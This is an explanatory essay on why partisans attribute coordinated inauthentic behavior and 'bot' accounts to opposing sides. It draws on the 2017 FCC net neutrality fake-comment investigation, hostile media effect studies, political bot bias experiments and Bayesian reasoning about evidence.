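# Why observers attribute coordinated inauthentic behavior in opposite directions

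## What coordinated inauthentic behavior is and how verdicts on it come apart

Coordinated inauthentic behavior is activity by accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or who is behind them. Facebook popularized the phrase in 2018, when it removed a series of pages and accounts for such behavior. Gleicher (2018), who led the enforcement team, set out to explain how it differed from "fake news". Astroturfing, an older term, means organized activity that imitates spontaneous support from ordinary people. The two overlap a good deal, but a set of accounts posing as independent local newspapers would fit the newer term without imitating popular support, and a company can astroturf using paper letters instead of online accounts.

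People who look at the same burst of political posts often disagree about whether anyone faked it and, if so, which side did. Some of this disagreement comes from their prior beliefs, and some from weak evidence. A simpler cause is that people use "bot", "troll" and "fake" to mean different things and treat several separate questions as one.

### Bots, trolls and sock puppets

A bot is an account whose posts are controlled by software. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) describes how the word has also been used for web crawlers, chatbots and hijacked computers that send spam, and argues that these different meanings led researchers and legislators to misunderstand one another. For example, writers on political manipulation sometimes cite estimates that bots produce more than half of all web traffic, but the bots in those estimates are crawlers and similar programs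 that never talk to anyone on a social network.

A sock puppet is a false identity that someone uses to talk to others online, usually by hand. A paid troll posts for money, often through sock puppets. *The bot scare* (Kazemi, 2019) reports that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that posed as American voters around the 2016 election, had 400 to 500 employees in 2015. Those employees were not bots. Kazemi, who builds bots, found that people in political arguments often used "bot" to mean little more than someone they disagreed with. For example, critics of David Hogg, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting who became an activist, called him a "paid bot".

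Automation, false identity and coordination can each occur without the others. Wikipedia's editing bots do routine maintenance and impersonate nobody. A person who argues in a comment thread under one invented name is using a sock puppet but isn't coordinating with anyone. Coordination without false accounts is also common. In June 2020, fans of Korean pop music flooded hashtags such as #WhiteLivesMatter with clips of their favorite singers. The Intercept (2020) reported that some of them, along with teenagers on TikTok, also reserved tickets to Donald Trump's rally in Tulsa and then stayed away. These were real fans, but Trump's campaign might still have called the reservations inauthentic, with some reason, because the people who made them didn't plan to attend.

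### A rule written for enforcement

Facebook needed the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" to decide which accounts to remove, and this purpose shaped its meaning. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019) explained that the company judged accounts by their behavior, not by what they said or who ran them. He wrote that most of the content in inauthentic campaigns is not provably false and would be acceptable if it came from a genuine audience. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, describes a takedown on X that included 200 accounts making complaints that any real customer might make, about electricity prices, strain on the grid and data-center companies profiting at consumers' expense.

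Who ran the accounts still affected the penalty. Under the 2019 policy, if fake accounts were central to a domestic campaign, Facebook removed the accounts, pages and groups directly involved in it. If a foreign actor or a government was responsible, Facebook removed everything connected to the operation and to the people and organizations behind it. For spam and faked engagement, it might only issue a warning or show the posts to fewer people.

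The definition has also changed over time. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defines the offence as a coordinated effort "to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal", with fake accounts at its center. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since dropped public debate from the definition. Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy now requires that false identities be central to the operation and that operators "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". An earlier version of the broader ban on inauthentic behavior covered deceiving users about how popular something was, but the current list omits it. Two observers who agree on every fact of a case can therefore disagree about the label because they are thinking of rules from different years.

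"Inauthentic" is harder to apply than "coordinated". The legal scholar evelyn douek, whom the Berkman Klein Center quotes in *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020), wrote that the two qualities "are not binary states but matters of degree". A volunteer may accept a campaign's money and post under her own name, a party member may paste from a script, and a fan club may agree on a hashtag and an hour to post. An observer who asks only whether these are real people who believe what they post will probably find them authentic. Another may call them inauthentic after asking whether the posts would have appeared without an organizer whom readers cannot see.

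During the 2020 US election, a marketing firm whose clients included the conservative group Turning Point USA "recruited a staff of teenagers to pose as unaffiliated voters", according to Facebook, as quoted in CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021). Wired's *What Even Is 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior' on Platforms?* reports that most of their messages were replies to news posts, and that they generally cast doubt on the electoral process and played down Covid-19. The communication researcher Shannon McGregor responded that campaigns routinely enlist supporters in coordinated social media work, and that platforms enforce a blurred line inconsistently. Her point seems right about the coordination, but it is a weaker defense of the pose. A staff member who poses as an unaffiliated voter misstates a fact that readers would use to weigh the comment, even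 if the opinion is sincere.

### The separate questions within attribution

Attributing a burst of posts means answering at least one of four questions: whether each account is what it claims to be, whether it coordinates with others, who the sponsor is (the person, company, party or state that directs or pays for the operation), and whether the activity had any effect. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

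Political spam, for example, can look like an influence operation at first, but its operators deceive people for money. Gleicher (2020), in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, described operators around the world who used American political topics to draw people to websites full of advertisements or to sell merchandise. An observer who concludes that the other party is behind these accounts because they are deceptive has made a mistake, and more evidence about the accounts would not correct it.

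Journalists made a similar leap with Hamilton 68, a public dashboard that followed 600 Twitter accounts. Its makers had chosen accounts that represented the Russian state, patriotic pro-Russian accounts, and accounts that boosted those two groups. News outlets repeatedly reported its trending topics as the work of "Russian bots", though the project's communications director objected that bots were only a small part of the network, as Kazemi recounts. The outlets had treated data on what pro-Russian accounts were discussing as evidence that the accounts were automated and of who directed them.

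People most often skip the question of whether a campaign influenced anyone. Proof that a network was fake does not show that it did, and overestimating its influence can help the people who ran it. CJR reported that Facebook uses the term "perception hacking" for operators' attempts to exploit the fear of foreign influence by persuading people that such campaigns work better than they do.

### Three patterns of opposite verdicts

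Opposite verdicts can take three forms. Two observers may disagree about whether the same accounts are fake, in which case at least one of them is wrong, provided they mean the same thing by "fake". Or each side may accuse the other side's accounts. These accusations concern different accounts, so both may be true or both false, and proof against one side doesn't clear the other. Finally, both sides may agree that an operation took place but name opposite sponsors. Fake accounts that appear to support a cause can discredit it once someone exposes them, so the same posts may be consistent with either overzealous supporters or saboteurs.

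The 2017 fight over net neutrality in the United States is an unusually well-documented example of opposing sides accusing each other. Net neutrality rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging more for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the providers, proposed to repeal the rules and took public comments online. Much like a social media profile, the name and address on a comment present its view as that of a particular person.

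Accusations soon came from both sides. In May, Pressman (2017) reported in *Turns Out Almost All Non-Spam Net Neutrality Comments Support Rules* that 440,000 comments against the rules had identical wording. In July, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, said it had found 1.3 million probably fake comments supporting the rules, with addresses in France, Russia and Germany (Pressman, 2017, *Conservative Group Says Pro Net Neutrality Comments Were Faked*).

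The two sides then drew opposite conclusions from the same study. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, had commissioned it from the analytics firm Emprata. Emprata's *FCC Restoring Internet Freedom Docket* reports that 60% of the 21.8 million comments opposed repeal, but that 61% favored it once the 7.75 million comments from disposable email domains, nearly all of them against repeal, were excluded. Broadband for America also excluded foreign comments and told the FCC that 69.9% of the rest favored repeal, according to the Benton Institute's *Survey*. The advocacy group Fight for the Future, in *Cable industry's own study shows their plan to kill net neutrality* (2017), pointed instead to the comments that people had written themselves, which ran about 73 to 1 against repeal. Emprata had warned that it could not authenticate any of the comments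 and that any conclusion would depend on which ones the reader considered real.

### What investigators found in the net neutrality comments

In May 2021, New York Attorney General Letitia James published the results of a long investigation, which found that nearly 18 million of some 22 million comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press). The fake comments came from three places.

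| Position | Fake comments | Identities on them | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| For repeal | More than 8.5 million | Real people, without their consent | Marketing firms working for the broadband industry's $4.2 million campaign |
| Against repeal | More than 7.7 million | Invented | One 19-year-old computer science student in California |
| Against repeal | More than 1.6 million | Fake names, many with foreign addresses | Unknown |

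Both accusations were true, and the fakery was on a similar scale. Subtracting the fakes from Emprata's totals leaves roughly 3.8 million comments against repeal and fewer than 100,000 for it. This suggests that genuine opinion in the docket was mostly against repeal, though nobody has verified the remaining comments one by one.

Journalists had uncovered part of the industry's role two years earlier. The FCC had let campaigners upload comments in bulk, and its records showed who uploaded what. For *The New Way To Hack Democracy*, BuzzFeed News checked large samples of the email addresses from 1.9 million comments uploaded by a consultancy called Media Bridge against a database of hacked records. It found 94% of the sampled addresses in a single data breach. No other large uploader's comments overlapped with that breach by more than 50%. Names and street addresses matched the stolen records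 down to an underscore where a space should have been, and one of the signatories had been dead for more than a year. Media Bridge denied fraud and said a high match rate was a sign of validity, since most Americans appear in some breached database. That might explain a high overlap with hacked data in general, but not why one uploader's comments matched one breach so closely.

The Attorney General's office could go further because it had legal powers. It obtained tens of thousands of internal emails, along with planning documents, bank records and invoices, according to the Benton Institute's *New York Office of the Attorney General*. To sign people up, the industry's campaign had hired lead generators, firms that collect consumers' details in exchange for prizes and discounts. Nearly all of these firms made up the responses. One advertising firm said its ads had persuaded more than 1.5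 million people, but investigators found that it had copied about 1.4 million names from the breach and most of the rest from an earlier FCC campaign, as BuzzFeed News reported in *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign" That Spawned Millions Of Fake*. The student's commenters were instead random combinations of first names, last names, streets and cities, probably from a website that generates fake names, according to passages quoted by the conservative blog Hot Air in *NY Attorney General finds 82% of public comments on net neutrality were fake* (2021).

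These findings supplied ground truth, which is independent knowledge of which items are fake and who produced them. The 2017 analysts had lacked this knowledge, and the docket itself held almost none. Pew Research Center found that only 3% of comments had definitely gone through the FCC's email validation. With ground truth, one can measure how well an earlier test performed. A false negative is a fake that the test misses, and a false positive is a genuine item that it flags. Sensitivity is the share of all fakes that it catches.

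The industry group's filter removed about 9.5 million comments against repeal, close to the 9.3 million fakes that investigators later counted on that side. It removed only 578 of the 8.6 million comments for repeal. The similar totals don't prove that it removed exactly the right comments, but it evidently caught most of the fakes on one side and almost none on the other. The student's invented identities could be detected by their disposable email domains, while the stolen identities came with real addresses. This is also why Emprata's address check rated the comments for repeal as more valid.

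Other researchers emailed commenters to ask whether they had really filed, a test with the opposite weakness. The owner of a stolen identity can write back and deny the comment, but an email to an invented person's throwaway address will usually go unanswered. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said They Support Ajit Pai's Plan… Were Fake* (2017) reported that nearly all the support for repeal was fake and nearly all the support for the rules was real. It acknowledged fake comments in favor of the rules and called them fairly obvious. Still, readers who trusted the email survey and readers who trusted the industry's filter would each have had numbers to support the claim that the other side was cheating.

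False positives were also a danger. Form letters made up about 90% of the comments against repeal and nearly all of those for it, so a test that treated repeated text as fake would have wrongly flagged every real person who signed a letter on an advocacy group's website. Fight for the Future complained that organized participation was being confused with fraud in this way. The docket also had an unusually high base rate, with fakes making up about four in five comments. Where fakes are rare, a much larger share of the items the same test flags would be genuine.

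Even this investigation left questions open. It established who paid for the industry's campaign, and internal documents described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. But the office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, although campaign organizers had ignored warning signs. The lead generators paid the penalties. Three firms paid $4.4 million in 2021, and three more paid $615,000 in a later settlement that Fox Business covered in *'Secret campaign' used thousands of New Yorkers' identities without consent to influence federal policy*. It is doubtful that the comments changed anything. The FCC refused to delay its decision, saying Pai had not relied on the bogus comments to draft his proposal, and the commissioners then voted 3–2 along party lines.

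The closest thing to a dispute over sponsors in this case concerns the 1.6 million comments of unknown origin. Many carried foreign addresses, so they probably include many of the comments that the National Legal and Policy Center flagged in July 2017. The group's president said then that deception on this scale had made the whole process "unmanageable and meaningless". Pressman observed at the time that a meaningless process helped the opponents of the rules, who had more support from industry than from the public. A supporter of net neutrality could therefore suspect that opponents had sabotaged the process. An opponent could instead suspect a careless ally of the supporters, but nobody has produced evidence for either theory.

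## How partisanship changes which accounts look fake

Each side in the net neutrality fight accused the other of faking comments. Investigators established who had faked what about four years later. People who make such accusations before the evidence is in tend to accuse their opponents. Psychologists had studied a similar tendency long before social media existed, called the hostile media effect, in which opposed partisans tend to see the same coverage as biased against their own side. Experiments with tweets and Twitter profiles have since found a similar partisan split in judgments about whether a person or a bot is behind a post.

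### Two audiences for the same news clips

The original experiment used television news about the September 1982 massacre of civilians in Lebanon's Sabra and Chatila refugee camps. Christian militiamen had entered the camps after the Israeli army moved into West Beirut, and people disagreed sharply about how much responsibility Israel bore. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 36 minutes of network coverage to 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab, and 49 as neutral or mixed. The students rated the programs from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favor), with 5 meaning fair. Pro-Israeli students gave an average rating of 2.9, and pro-Arab students gave 6.7.

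The two groups also disagreed about what the clips contained. Pro-Israeli students estimated that 16% of the references to Israel were favorable and 57% unfavorable. Pro-Arab students estimated 42% and 26%. The researchers did not count the actual references. Each group expected the clips to turn neutral viewers against its own side. Pro-Israeli students thought that 68% of neutral viewers would come away more negative toward Israel, while pro-Arab students estimated 37%.

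Vallone and colleagues proposed that partisans hold coverage to different standards of fairness, and that they also perceive or remember the content itself differently. Under the first mechanism, someone who believes the facts overwhelmingly favor one side will regard an evenly balanced report as distorted, and so will someone who believes the opposite. The students' estimates of the references suggest the second mechanism. A large gap in perceived bias remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for how favorable each student thought the content was, so different standards seem to contribute as well. The experiment could not separate what students noticed during the clips from what they remembered afterwards.

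In both partisan groups, the students who considered themselves more knowledgeable about the conflict saw more bias against their side. They also tended to be more emotionally involved, so it's hard to say how much of the pattern comes from knowledge.

Neutral students gave the coverage an average of 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli rating. The researchers advised against concluding from this that the programs leaned against Israel, partly because the better-informed neutral students fell midway between the two partisan groups. The study had no independent measure of how fair the coverage was, so the gap between partisans shows that they can't all be right, but not who is wrong.

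The effect does not always appear. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers surveyed 160 registered voters by telephone, and 66% said that the media had been fair. Of those who saw a bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of both candidates to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Most of these participants had no strong feelings about the candidates and had lost interest in the campaign. People who argue over a burst of political posts usually care about the issue, so they are probably more like the students in the Beirut experiment.

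### How large the effect is

Researchers distinguish two versions of the effect because few news reports are perfectly neutral. In the absolute hostile media effect, opposed partisans see a neutral report as biased in opposite directions. In the relative effect, the report does lean one way and both groups notice, but each sees it as less friendly to its own side than the other group does. The relative version may be the better model for influence operations, since two observers can agree that a wave of posts for one party includes some fake accounts but disagree about whether the fakes are a tenth of the wave or most of it.

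*The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020) combined 46 results from 23 studies and estimated an average effect of g = 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.93. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average ratings, measured in standard deviations. At 0.67, if one supporter of each side is picked at random, there is about a 68% chance that each will see the coverage as less friendly to their own side than the other person does. If partisanship made no difference, the chance would be 50%.

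The size of the effect did not differ significantly between the absolute and relative versions. The work is a master's thesis, but Krismer registered the analysis in advance, and four statistical checks gave no sign that unpublished null results had inflated the estimate.

An earlier meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim, from 2011, covered 34 studies and reported a correlation of .296, equivalent to roughly 0.62 on Krismer's scale. Krismer objected that it mixed experiments in which everyone saw the same report with surveys about the media in general, but the similar averages suggest that this did not distort the result much. Hansen and Kim also found a stronger effect among people more involved with the topic, as the failed studies from 1980 would suggest. Krismer found no significant difference, but could easily have missed one with only 23 studies.

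A version of the effect appears in beliefs about online deception. *The Hostile Misinformation Effect* (van Erkel, Hameleers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,045 people in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland around the 2024 European Parliament elections. Respondents believed that misinformation targeted their own party much more than the opposing one. This belief was stronger among people with strong party identities, an interest in politics, or extreme or right-wing views. The survey asked about the campaign rather than a fixed set of posts, so some respondents may have been describing real differences in what they had seen. But supporters of opposing parties can't both be right that their own party was the main target.

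People sometimes label claims as misinformation for weak reasons. During Australia's 2025 federal election, researchers asked 38 people to collect examples of political misinformation and explain each choice. The most common explanation was that the claim contradicted what the person already knew. A fact-checker reviewed the 254 examples and found that 10% were false and 37% were true.

### Tweets from the other party look more like bots

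Political bot bias is the tendency to judge posts from the other political side as more likely to come from bots. The researchers who named it ran four studies with 1,986 Americans in total, recruited online in samples that matched the census for age, sex and ethnicity. Participants had to choose whether they felt closer to the Democrats or the Republicans, so people who only leaned toward a party counted as members of it.

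In the May 2019 study, participants read four tweets, each followed by a stereotypically liberal reply and a stereotypically conservative one. They rated every reply from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). Participants in an August 2021 study rated 16 real tweets on the same scale. In October 2021, participants judged descriptions of tweets on a scale from 0 (definitely humans) to 100 (definitely bots). The last column of the table gives the gap between the parties in standard deviations.

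| Study | Tweets | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 (1–7) | Liberal | 3.17 | 3.69 | 0.46 |
| May 2019 (1–7) | Conservative | 4.39 | 3.82 | 0.49 |
| August 2021 (1–7) | Liberal | 3.39 | 3.70 | 0.38 |
| August 2021 (1–7) | Conservative | 4.17 | 3.85 | 0.38 |
| October 2021 (0–100) | Pro-Clinton | 54.5 | 56.9 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| October 2021 (0–100) | Pro-Trump | 59.3 | 42.6 | 0.64 |

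The gaps are moderate, between a third and a little over half of a point on the seven-point scale. Most averages are near the middle of the scale, so few participants can have been certain that their opponents' tweets came from bots.

The August 2021 study tested whether the bias would disappear when there was a real difference to notice. It matched eight tweets from a database of posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency with eight tweets by ordinary users that had the same keywords and dates. Participants did tell the two sets apart, rating the Russian tweets 4.26 on average and the ordinary ones 3.29, a large difference (d = 0.89). But the partisan gap was equally large for both sets. This suggests that partisanship adds to the effect of whatever real cues people pick up.

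The researchers called the Russian tweets verified bots, but the agency relied on paid trolls, so a participant who answered "human" may often have been correct. The result shows that people noticed something odd about eight pieces of covert propaganda, not that they recognized automation. For the ordinary users, the researchers accepted only accounts with very low scores from a bot classifier, which may have made them look more human than typical accounts. With only eight tweets in each set, the particular tweets chosen could also explain much of the difference.

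In October 2021, participants read descriptions of tweets instead of the tweets themselves. One description said that thousands of tweets supporting Hillary Clinton and calling the result fraudulent had appeared immediately after the 2016 election, and the other said the same had happened for Donald Trump in 2020. Since the descriptions differed only in the candidate and the year, the answers must mostly reflect what people already believed about each side. Participants who showed more of the bias also tended to feel colder toward the other party, but the correlation was weak (−.12).

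### Spotting bots and being ready to say "bot"

People can misjudge accounts because they can't see the difference between bots and humans, or because they are too quick or too slow to say "bot". Average ratings don't separate these problems, but signal detection theory does. Let H be the share of bots that someone correctly calls bots, and F the share of humans that the same person wrongly calls bots. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

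d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The value d′ measures how well someone tells bots from humans, and it is zero for a person who guesses. Psychologists usually call it "sensitivity", but that word also means the share of fakes that a test detects. The criterion, c, is how much evidence someone needs before saying "bot". A person with a high c rarely calls an account a bot and misses many bots.

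In September 2020, researchers applied this approach to 113 Americans who each judged 50 real Twitter profiles. Two bot classifiers had rated half of the profiles as more likely than not to be bots. Participants were only modestly able to tell the two halves apart, and they leaned toward "human", which they answered about 76% of the time for a typical profile. They were more willing to answer "bot" the further a profile's politics were from their own. Participants who reported more experience with social media did worse, perhaps because users rarely find out whether their guesses were right.

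It is less clear whether politics also affected discrimination in this study. According to the abstract, participants discriminated better among profiles with opposing views, but according to the discussion section, they did better with profiles they agreed with, and the pattern differed between liberals and conservatives. That difference comes from an unplanned analysis, for which 113 people is a small sample. The study also used the classifiers' scores in place of ground truth, so a participant who disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong. The scores did have some validity, since about a year later Twitter had suspended seven of the 13 highest-scoring profiles and none of the lowest-scoring ones.

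*Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) describes a larger experiment, in which 619 people sorted Twitter profiles into humans and bots. The appendix to *Not Our Kind of Crowd!* gives the statistical models for each kind of mistake. Converting their coefficients into percentages yields these error rates for a typical participant:

| Participants | Profiles | Bots taken for humans | Humans taken for bots |
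|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Pro-Democratic | 79% | 15% |
| Democrats | Pro-Republican | 54% | 33% |
| Republicans | Pro-Republican | 67% | 22% |
| Republicans | Pro-Democratic | 68% | 26% |

Democrats were much more lenient toward their own side. They missed more of its bots and mistook fewer of its human users for bots. Republicans' mistakes hardly changed with a profile's politics.

Even so, neither party was better at the task. Half of the profiles were bots, so both parties would have been wrong about 45% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing. The same percentages imply a d′ of about 0.33 for both parties on pro-Republican profiles. On pro-Democratic ones, it was 0.20 for Republicans and 0.24 for Democrats. Partisanship therefore seems to have changed how readily people said "bot" but barely affected their poor ability to spot one.

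Each of these models covers six profiles and about 41,000 observations, or roughly eleven for every pairing of a participant with a profile. Unless participants judged each profile that many times, the published margins of error are too narrow. The difference between the parties is large enough that it would probably remain after a correction.

The experiments gave conflicting results on which party is more biased. Democrats distinguished more sharply between the two sides in May 2019, in August 2021 and in the 619-person experiment. Republicans did so in October 2021, when they rated the pro-Clinton tweets 14 points more bot-like than the pro-Trump ones, while Democrats' ratings differed by 5 points. In the study of 113 people, liberals were more inclined than conservatives to answer "bot" overall, but in May 2019 the two parties' overall averages were nearly identical, at 3.78 and 3.76.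 It seems unwise to conclude from these results that either party is worse at judging accounts. The direction of the bias is more consistent. When partisans judged the same material differently, each side was usually more suspicious of the other.

### Whether one side simply had more bots

Perhaps Democrats were right to be suspicious. Russian operators in 2016 mostly supported Trump, and there is some evidence of a wider imbalance. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) released politically neutral automated accounts on Twitter, each of which started by following a different news source. They found that partisan accounts, especially conservative ones, tended to follow more automated accounts. If conservative bots are more common, it makes sense to give a conservative tweet a higher rating.

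An imbalance in the number of bots could raise both Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of conservative tweets, but it can't by itself explain why the two parties rated the same tweets differently.

In May 2019, Democrats rated conservative replies 1.22 points more bot-like than liberal ones, while Republicans rated them only 0.13 points more bot-like. These ratings fit equal bias in both parties as well as they fit bias among Democrats alone. If an impartial reader would have rated the conservative replies about 0.68 points more bot-like, and party loyalty moved each group by about 0.55 points in its own favor, Democrats would see a difference of about 1.2 points and Republicans about 0.1, as observed.

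Ratings by political independents could help decide between these readings. Independents saw a difference between liberal and conservative tweets in some cases but not in others. This suggests that the answer is somewhere in between, though independents' ratings don't establish the truth any more than the neutral students' ratings did in the Beirut experiment.

The same uncertainty affects the 619-person experiment, because it used so few profiles. If the pro-Democratic bots happened to be more convincing than the pro-Republican ones, Republicans who favored their own side could still have made about the same number of mistakes with both kinds.

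A better form of the objection is that Democrats and Republicans have heard different things about bots. Someone who has read a lot about Russian support for Trump has more reason to suspect pro-Trump accounts than someone who hasn't. The two could disagree about whether a tweet came from a bot without either reasoning badly, because they started with different estimates of how common such bots are.

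In a survey of 452 Twitter users, also from *Not our kind of crowd!*, Democrats and Republicans were equally worried about bots, but each expected bots to serve the other side. Participants rated how likely each party's supporters were to be fooled by bots, with higher numbers meaning more likely. Democrats gave Republicans 4.42 and their own party 2.83, while Republicans gave Democrats 3.86 and their own party 3.31. Like Democrats, independents rated Republicans as more vulnerable, giving them 4.21 and Democrats 3.44. They may have been responding to a real imbalance, or to the same news stories.

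Different information probably explains part of the gap, but loyalty can produce a similar gap even when both sides have the same information. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment that assigned people to teams at random, so the teams did not differ in what they knew. People were still more willing to accept information that suited their team and to reject information that didn't. Judgments about bots show the same kind of shift in criterion. However, the experiment concerned whether claims were true, and nobody seems to have run an equivalent one on whether accounts are fake.

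### "Bot" as an accusation

Some results suggest that people don't always mean it when they call an account a bot, though all of these experiments assume they do. *Misinformation on social media* (Wischnewski, 2022) reports that people saw accounts that shared their views as more human-like and opposing accounts as more bot-like. About 600 Americans took part in the surveys behind this work, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service. The profiles they saw were strongly partisan and varied in how automated they looked.

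Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) point out in *You are a Bot!* that one of these experiments did not find the bias in the main group of participants, only among more experienced Twitter users. Wischnewski and her coauthors suggested that people who already knew about bots, or spent more time on social media, might call an account a bot to express disagreement and discredit it, but they had little evidence for this at the time.

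Assenmacher and colleagues looked for such evidence in actual arguments. They collected about 22 million English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to the end of 2022 that contained the word "bot". Two annotators labeled 2,000 of them by hand, and the researchers trained a language model on these labels. The model found more than 9 million replies that accused someone of being a bot. These accusations became much more common from around 2017. People had used the word to accuse accounts of being automated, but they came to use it mainly to deny that the other person was human, which the researchers describe as a form of dehumanization.

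They concluded that nobody should simply treat such accusations as ground truth for training or testing a bot detector. That seems right, although their data could make accusers look less accurate than they were. The collection includes the accusing tweets but often lacks the accused accounts, because those accounts no longer existed. Some of them were probably bots that Twitter had removed.

Assenmacher and colleagues summarize a smaller study in which Halperin read 525 comments that mentioned bots on Israeli politicians' Facebook posts before the country's 2019 elections. Commenters disagreed widely about what a bot was. Some ignored the word's technical meaning and used it to belittle right-wing users who were plainly human. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* also argues that the term's vagueness makes this easier, because it lets people blame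 bots for most of what they dislike online.

Evidence about an account might change the mind of someone who sincerely believes it is automated, but it probably won't persuade someone who calls it a bot to mean that its opinions are worthless. Researchers can't use rating scales to distinguish the two, so political bot bias may include some insults as well as mistaken beliefs. The larger gaps among experienced users are consistent with some ratings being insults, but they don't prove it.

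People treat a post very differently when they sincerely believe it came from a bot. In August 2022, researchers studying political bot bias showed 500 Americans a tweet praising a politician from the party they opposed, either Ted Cruz or Joe Biden. They told half that a person had posted it and the other half that a bot had. On seven-point scales, trust in the message averaged 3.02 among participants who thought a person had written it and 1.72 among those who thought a bot had. Ratings of how seriously the tweet deserved to be taken averaged 3.50 and 2.12, respectively.

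Some of this discounting is reasonable, since a bot's post is poor evidence that any voter holds the opinion. Participants in the bot group had seen an example of many accounts posting the same tweet at once, which may have lowered their trust further. Everyone in the study judged a tweet from the opposing side, so it is unknown whether people discount an ally's post as heavily when they learn a bot wrote it.

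## How the same evidence can move two people apart

Different starting beliefs can explain why two people disagree about the same posts. It is less obvious how the same evidence could make one of them more suspicious and the other less. Bayes' rule, the standard probability rule for revising a belief, shows when this can happen. It also helps explain why a web traffic chart convinced people in October 2026 that Russian bots had gone quiet.

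### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A 30% probability corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Let H be the claim that someone organized a surge of posts, and E a piece of evidence about it. Then:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, which express what a person believed before seeing the evidence. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the two gives the new odds. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

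Dramatic evidence can therefore be worthless. Suppose a hashtag goes from nothing to 50,000 posts in an hour. If a genuine outburst is as likely as an organized campaign to produce that jump, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the jump gives no reason to favor either explanation.

Two people with different priors who interpret evidence in the same way will still disagree after seeing it, but they will move in the same direction. With a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning the evidence is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, someone who began at 5% rises to 17%, and someone who began at 50% rises to 80%. They move in opposite directions only if one assigns a ratio above 1 and the other assigns a ratio below 1.

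### Mistakes about public opinion

The denominator of the likelihood ratio, P(E | not H), is the probability of seeing the posts if nobody organized them. It depends on what an observer thinks ordinary people believe. Someone who thinks few people hold a view will find it very improbable that many would express it, unless somebody faked the posts.

Suppose 20 strangers reply to a post about a housing policy, and eight support it. The policy has 40% public support, but one observer thinks it has only 10%. Before counting the replies, this observer and a better-informed one both think there is a 10% chance that someone organized them. Both also assume that an organizer would be equally likely to produce any number of supporters from one to 20, so the chance of exactly eight is 5%. The table shows each observer's updated probability that the replies were organized, assuming genuine replies are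 a random sample of the public. The last row adds a third observer, who also estimates 10% support but allows a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 40%.

| Observer's estimate of public support | Chance of eight supporters if replies are genuine | Likelihood ratio | New probability that someone organized them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18% | 0.28 | 3% |
| 10%, with certainty | 0.04% | 140 | 94% |
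| 10%, but perhaps 40% | 3.6% | 1.4 | 13% |

The observer who ends up at 94% has made no error in logic and may feel no hostility toward the policy's supporters. The suspicion comes from complete confidence in a wrong estimate of public opinion. The observer in the last row has much the same estimate but allows that it could be wrong, so seeing a surprising number of supporters makes this observer only slightly more suspicious.

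Real replies are not a random sample of public opinion. A popular supporter may have shared the post with thousands of followers who agree. An observer who forgets this will find genuine replies suspicious even if they have an accurate poll.

People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In a 1977 study, Lee Ross and his colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's". Those who agreed thought that most other students would too. They also thought that refusing revealed more about someone's personality than agreeing did, while those who refused thought the reverse. Some of this may be reasonable, since a person's own opinion is weak evidence of what similar people think. But anyone who overestimates support for their own side will underestimate support for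 the other, like the observer who estimated 10%.

Ross and Andrew Ward described a related tendency, naive realism. People believe they see the world objectively, and they expect reasonable people with the same information to agree with them. They therefore explain disagreement by supposing that the other person is uninformed, irrational or biased. Deciding that the other person doesn't exist similarly preserves the belief that real, informed people agree. Naive realism may also explain why people are too sure of their estimates of public opinion.

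The research on these tendencies wasn't about fake accounts, so their role in accusations of fakery is plausible but unproven. In a related 1990s study, supporters and opponents of abortion rights greatly overestimated how extreme the other side's views were. This mistake could even have the opposite effect, leading someone to accept an impostor's extreme caricature as a typical post by a real opponent.

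### One report and two readers

Suppose two people each think there is a 30% chance that someone organized a surge. They then read an investigative group's report, which concludes that someone did. The first reader thinks the group had an 80% chance of publishing this conclusion if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds rise from 0.43 to 3.4, which is a probability of 77%. The second reader puts those chances at 20% and 40%, so the ratio is 0.5, the odds fall to 0.21, and the probability drops to 18%. After reading the same report, they are about 60 percentage points apart.

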